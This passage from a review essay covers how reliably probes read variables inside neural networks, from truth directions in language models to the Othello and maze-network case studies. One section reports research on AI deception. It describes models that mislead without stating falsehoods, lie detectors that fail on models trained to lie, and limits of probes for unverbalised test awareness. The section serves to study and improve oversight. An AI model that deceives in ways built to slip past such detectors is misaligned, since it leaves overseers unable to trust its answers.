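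Interventions separated the two variables less clearly. Marks and Tegmark showed models a translation such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", shifted the activations along a probe's direction, and measured how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means it made the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. The table covers directions that run from the average activation of one class to that of the other.

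| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The likelihood direction had a large effect, although its probe classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they note that truth and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated in these translations. Negated translations would be more informative, because if the model computes plausibility and then adjusts for "not", making a negated statement look more likely should push the answer towards "FALSE".

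Probes also perform worse when the wording is unfamiliar to the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim et al., 2025) altered statements while preserving their meaning, by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering clauses, or translating them into French and Spanish. New probes were trained on each altered set, so a drop in performance could not come from testing a probe on a kind of text absent from its training data. On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The less probable the altered text was under the model, the further AUROC fell. Translation lowered it more than this relationship would predict.

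Haller and colleagues conclude that models encode truth in a way that depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. This differs from a case where a probe detects familiarity instead of truth, because such a probe might classify every misspelt statement as false, whereas here true and false misspelt statements became harder to tell apart. Heavy typos can also obscure what a statement means, which may leave the model with no good basis for judging it.

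Negation caused no such drop when the nonlinear probes were trained on negated statements. The model therefore still separated true statements from false ones, and the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from how the probes were trained.

### Probes for deception and test awareness

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without making a false statement. Even a perfect truth probe would not detect this kind of deception, because the answers contain no falsehoods.

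Conversation format also limits these detectors. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie but poorly to longer ones. *Did You Lie?* tested detectors on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. The detectors' success on prompted lies may therefore depend partly on the instruction to lie.

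Probes for whether a model recognises a test have a similar weakness. Devbunova's conventionally trained probes tracked the benchmark format at every layer tested, even though the training prompts had matching lengths. Some ordinary prompts rewritten as benchmark questions accidentally contained ready-made answers, which partly hid this weakness at first. The probes flagged only 55–70% of these prompts as tests, but 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

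An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), compared its probes with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. Those baselines can expose some shortcuts, but they may miss a probe's reliance on multiple-choice layout, which involves more than length and a few tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses more closely matched controls for some of its probes. The positive examples are sentences in which a model's reasoning mentions a test, and the negative examples are sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that never mentions one. This largely removes format as a cue, but because the positive sentences all mention tests, a probe may learn to detect that topic. Such a probe would be little use for finding awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

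### What successful training sets have in common

The truth probes that transfer best were usually trained on statements together with their opposites. Marks and Tegmark improved transfer by adding negated statements to a training set of statements about cities, mainly because the probes then did better on negated translations. Combining "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" helped similarly. The larger number always comes first in true statements of the first kind and second in those of the other, so a probe can't rely on the order. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on these comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two subjects have almost nothing in common.

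This is hard to explain if the probes read only surface features of number comparisons. Model size also mattered. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two kinds of comparison separated along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated along the same direction. Including opposites in the training data can cancel a misleading feature, but the probe can find a more general one only if the model encodes it.

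Prompts can also improve transfer between tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts when the model only read the statements. When each prompt included the question "Is the following correct?", the same kind of probe transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, but still not to the harder counting tasks. Directions found with different versions of the question were similar to one another but not to those from bare statements. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail when the model is asked to judge them.

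*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles the successes and failures by proposing that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. How well a probe transferred depended closely on how similar its direction was to the new domain's direction, after adjusting for how the activations normally vary. Domain-specific directions worked better than general ones for changing a model's output. One explanation in the paper is that only the domain-specific directions affect the output, and a general probe works by reading a mixture of them. The probe would then measure truth in general even though the model uses no single variable for it.

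Testing a probe on negated statements also fails to rule out some alternatives to truth, such as common belief. If most people believe that Paris is in France, they also believe that it is not in Italy. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't distinguish truth from common belief. Popular misconceptions can help separate the two because they are widely believed but false. True statements that almost nobody believes are much harder to collect, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers can't rule out every such alternative and still label their statements reliably.

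## First-hand reports of how the right variable was found

Researchers can test a probe against a rival variable only after someone has thought of one. Papers usually present a hypothesis together with the experiment that supports it, so readers learn little about how the hypothesis arose. In the Othello and maze projects, the researchers also published accounts of how they worked, including their hunches, dead ends and forecasts.

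### Doubts about a nonlinear board

Nanda distrusted the first Othello result before looking inside the network. He felt that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes and gradient edits were too powerful, because simpler techniques should be enough for someone who really understood the network.

He thought the network might store the board nonlinearly and use it in that form, or might store simpler features linearly, which the probe then combined. He favoured the second explanation because later layers can easily extract linearly stored features, but he regarded the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

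Nanda later learned that two other researchers had disagreed about the same point. Chris Olah had recorded his prediction that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of the original paper, expected a truly nonlinear one. Wattenberg then co-authored the paper with Nanda and colleagues that reported the linear representation. The disagreement is good evidence that the question was open, although Nanda heard of it second-hand. By Nanda's account, Olah predicted the form of the representation but did not name ownership as the variable.

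### From one neuron to new labels

Nanda knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing against a program for up to an hour. His main idea was to take apart one of the original nonlinear probes, but this looked tedious, so he explored the network instead. He measured how much each layer contributed directly to the scores of legal moves, then looked at the attention heads and found that some attended only to every second move. He now calls this his first hint, though he didn't recognise it at the time.

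Next, he tried activation patching. He wanted to compare two games with similar boards and a few different moves, but could not find a principled way to construct them. Instead, he took the first 30 moves of one game and changed the last, which made one previously legal square illegal. He copied activations from the original run into the altered one. Copying the activation of a single neuron in layer 5 restored 75% of the lost score for that square.

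To find out what the neuron responded to, Nanda looked at the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, that activated it most. In some of these positions D1 held a black disc and E2 a white one, and in others the colours were reversed. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, an equal mix of the two averages to zero on both squares. When Nanda multiplied the boards by −1 on alternate moves, the average became +1 on D1 and −1 on E2.

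He doesn't remember exactly how he thought of flipping the boards. He believes the idea came partly from these examples and partly from a plot of when the neuron was active. Within a game it was active on alternate moves, but these were odd moves in some games and even moves in others. His notes from the time record his next thought, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He was still thinking of the "next" and "previous" player, and Olah later suggested the clearer "mine" and "yours".

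Nanda's instinct was to check more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he went straight to training a probe, which he had never done before. He trained separate probes on odd and even moves, partly because this seemed easier to code than relabelling the discs. This experiment best explains why the colour labels failed.

Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days. That figure leaves out a lot of earlier work, since Li and colleagues had released their network, data and code, and Nanda had already written the software library he used. In *othello gpt 1*, Wong (2025) describes a similar sprint of 16 hours over two days, in which Wong found several new linear features in a network trained on a 6 × 6 board. Before the sprint, Wong had replicated the earlier Othello results in a separate project.

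### A mistaken label in the same project

Nanda also describes a wrong label he almost used. He had drafted a graph of neurons in layer 4 whose outputs lined up with the probe's "empty" directions, so each neuron seemed to compute that a particular square was empty. On reflection, he found this strange, because the network should not need many later neurons to work out which squares are empty when a single attention layer can probably do it.

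The neurons' outputs matched even better with the directions that raise the score of a move to each square, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9. A move is legal only on an empty square, so a high score for a square nearly guarantees that it is empty. Nanda suspects that the "empty" probe, which he had trained after layer 6, had learned to use this correlation. He also considered that the two sets of directions might overlap because the network uses emptiness to help decide which moves are legal.

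The probe's accuracy gave no warning of this problem. Nanda noticed it because he had asked how hard the variable should be to compute.

### Forecasts for the maze network

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alex Turner, who mentored the maze team and writes online as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast the team's findings. The team had finished its first phase of experiments but had not published them. Its members had recorded their own predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, because "researchers are less likely to share null results".

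The questions covered both behaviour and internal structure:

- Where would the mouse go when the cheese was outside its usual area, and which features of the maze would matter?
- Could a linear probe halfway through the network recover the cheese's coordinates with over 70% accuracy?
- How few activations would researchers have to edit to send the mouse to chosen places?
- Did the network have one goal, several goals that depended on the situation, or something stranger?

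Most readers expected the mouse to head for the top right but go to the cheese if it was close enough, and they were broadly right. They were less optimistic about editing. In the public comments, nobody gave more than a 40% chance that changing at most 0.01% of the activations would be enough, and most gave 15% or less. The team's edit to channel 55 changed one activation out of 32,768, or about 0.003% of that layer.

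However, the forecasts on editing can't be scored properly. The question required success in at least 75% of random mazes, but Mini and colleagues reported that the edit often worked and did not measure how often. Their results post also left the probe question unsettled because they had not yet released their work on linear probes.

The questions may also have helped readers guess the answers. One question was whether the network might contain a positive activation that represents where the agent is "trying" to go, such that changing it redirects the agent. This closely matches the channel 55 result. Most readers gave it a probability between 50% and 90%, but those estimates are weaker evidence of foresight because the wording suggested the finding. One reader had also already discussed the results with the team.

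Another question was whether the team would conclude that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Readers who gave a number put this at 60% to 85%, while one wrote "conclude what you want". The team had also expected two such goals. Mini and colleagues later called this a mistake, because the agent's goals were richer and they had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. The forecast could still count as correct, since "at least two" allows for more, and recording a prediction helps little if almost any result would satisfy it.

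### Which distances mattered

For individual distances, one reader also gave the probability that a shorter distance would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, after controlling for the other distances. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) later analysed these distances in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. The decision square is where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

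| Distance | Reader's forecast | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 90% | Strong evidence |
| Cheese to corner, steps | 92% | No stable effect |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 73% | Strong evidence |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Weak evidence |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | 35% | Probably a statistical artefact |
| Decision square to corner, steps | 32% | No stable effect |

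The reader correctly expected the cheese's distance from the corner to matter most, but was slightly more confident about distance in steps than about straight-line distance. The two measures are hard to tell apart by watching the mouse. Each helped predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese when used alone, but the effect of steps reversed when Grietzer and Turner included both.

The team's boldest forecast had mixed success. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for the number of steps. He based the idea on shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several drives, each stronger in situations like those where it earned rewards. The first analysis found the effect, and the team included it in the summary of its results. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did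 not reduce accuracy, and Turner later regretted making it a headline result. He made the prediction in advance, so hindsight can't explain why the first analysis matched it, but the match might be due to chance.

The first analysis also found, unexpectedly, that the mouse seemed more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. A reader, Dan Braun, warned that even the sign of such an effect can be misleading when the distances are correlated. Grietzer and Turner's further tests supported the view that this effect was an artefact.

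Turner had promised a retrospective post with the team's own answers, but it is not among the four posts listed in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), his index to the series. Those four posts include only the forecasts the team chose to mention.

Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that adding or subtracting activation vectors could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023 and raised it to 65% five days later. After the technique became popular, he cited the original 60% in a comment and called himself "extremely prescient". The original forecast was good, but the full record shows that he briefly thought the idea was more likely to fail than to work.

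A reader of the original questions suggested writing predictions in pairs, one for if an assumption holds and one for if it doesn't. Otherwise, a researcher can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumption. Nanda's odd and even probes came close to testing such a pair, because splitting the moves should help much more if the network encoded ownership than if it stored colour nonlinearly.

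### Where the ideas came from

In the Othello case, Nanda had a theoretical reason to look for a linear code, but the boards that activated one neuron suggested which variable it might contain. The symmetry between the players could have suggested the variable sooner, since anyone who knew the rules could have noticed that symmetry without examining the network.

The maze team made its main discovery by looking at plots. Grietzer was looking through the channels that the cheese vector affected when he noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Turner then had a hunch that moving the positive values would move the mouse, and was so eager to try it that he forgot to record a prediction. The cheese vector was the first edit the team tried, and they came up with it by analogy with work on truth directions in language models.

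The published papers on how networks represent numbers suggest that the idea for the right variable came from other sources. Levy and Geva start from answers with one wrong digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark start from peaks in a Fourier spectrum. But researchers often rearrange a paper after they know the result, so the order of a paper is weaker evidence of where an idea came from than Nanda's notes are. The belief-state experiments are the clearest case of theory supplying the variable itself.

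*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* describes a quick experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, prompted by the thought that such a representation might explain another team's recent finding. A linear map from the activations at each token predicted the score the model had given that token one step earlier. The map explained over 60% of the variance in this score in the second half of the network, except for the last layer. A probe for any property that makes text easier or harder to predict could be detecting this score instead.

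Unsupervised methods can find a feature before anyone has thought of a label, but someone still has to name it. Researchers had to interpret the chess feature for a knight on e2 or e7 before it suggested a flipped board. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how such names can turn out to be wrong on closer inspection. A feature that people took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label.

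### Failed guesses

Nanda attributes much of his speed to being decisive and following hypotheses that would be important if true. He also says that he was probably lucky and warns against generalising from one example. Suppose 30 researchers each spent a weekend on a bold guess with a one in ten chance of success. About three would have a discovery to write up and could honestly say that boldness had helped. Few people would hear about the other 27, who had been just as bold.

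Accounts written afterwards also make the route look more direct than it was. Nanda calls his own narrative "somewhat stylised", although he kept the code he wrote along the way and left in several dead ends. He saw the attention heads that drew on alternate moves before he had the idea, and they didn't lead him to it, though they now look like an obvious clue.

Some researchers publish guesses that turned out to be wrong. David Litman wrote a series of posts about an attention head in Maia-3, a chess-playing transformer, that had seemed to detect knight forks, positions in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. In the third, he reports that the earlier causal evidence had given a "spurious picture" and that the head does more than detect forks. However, Litman had a better description to publish. Researchers are much less likely to write up a wrong guess that leads to no new description.
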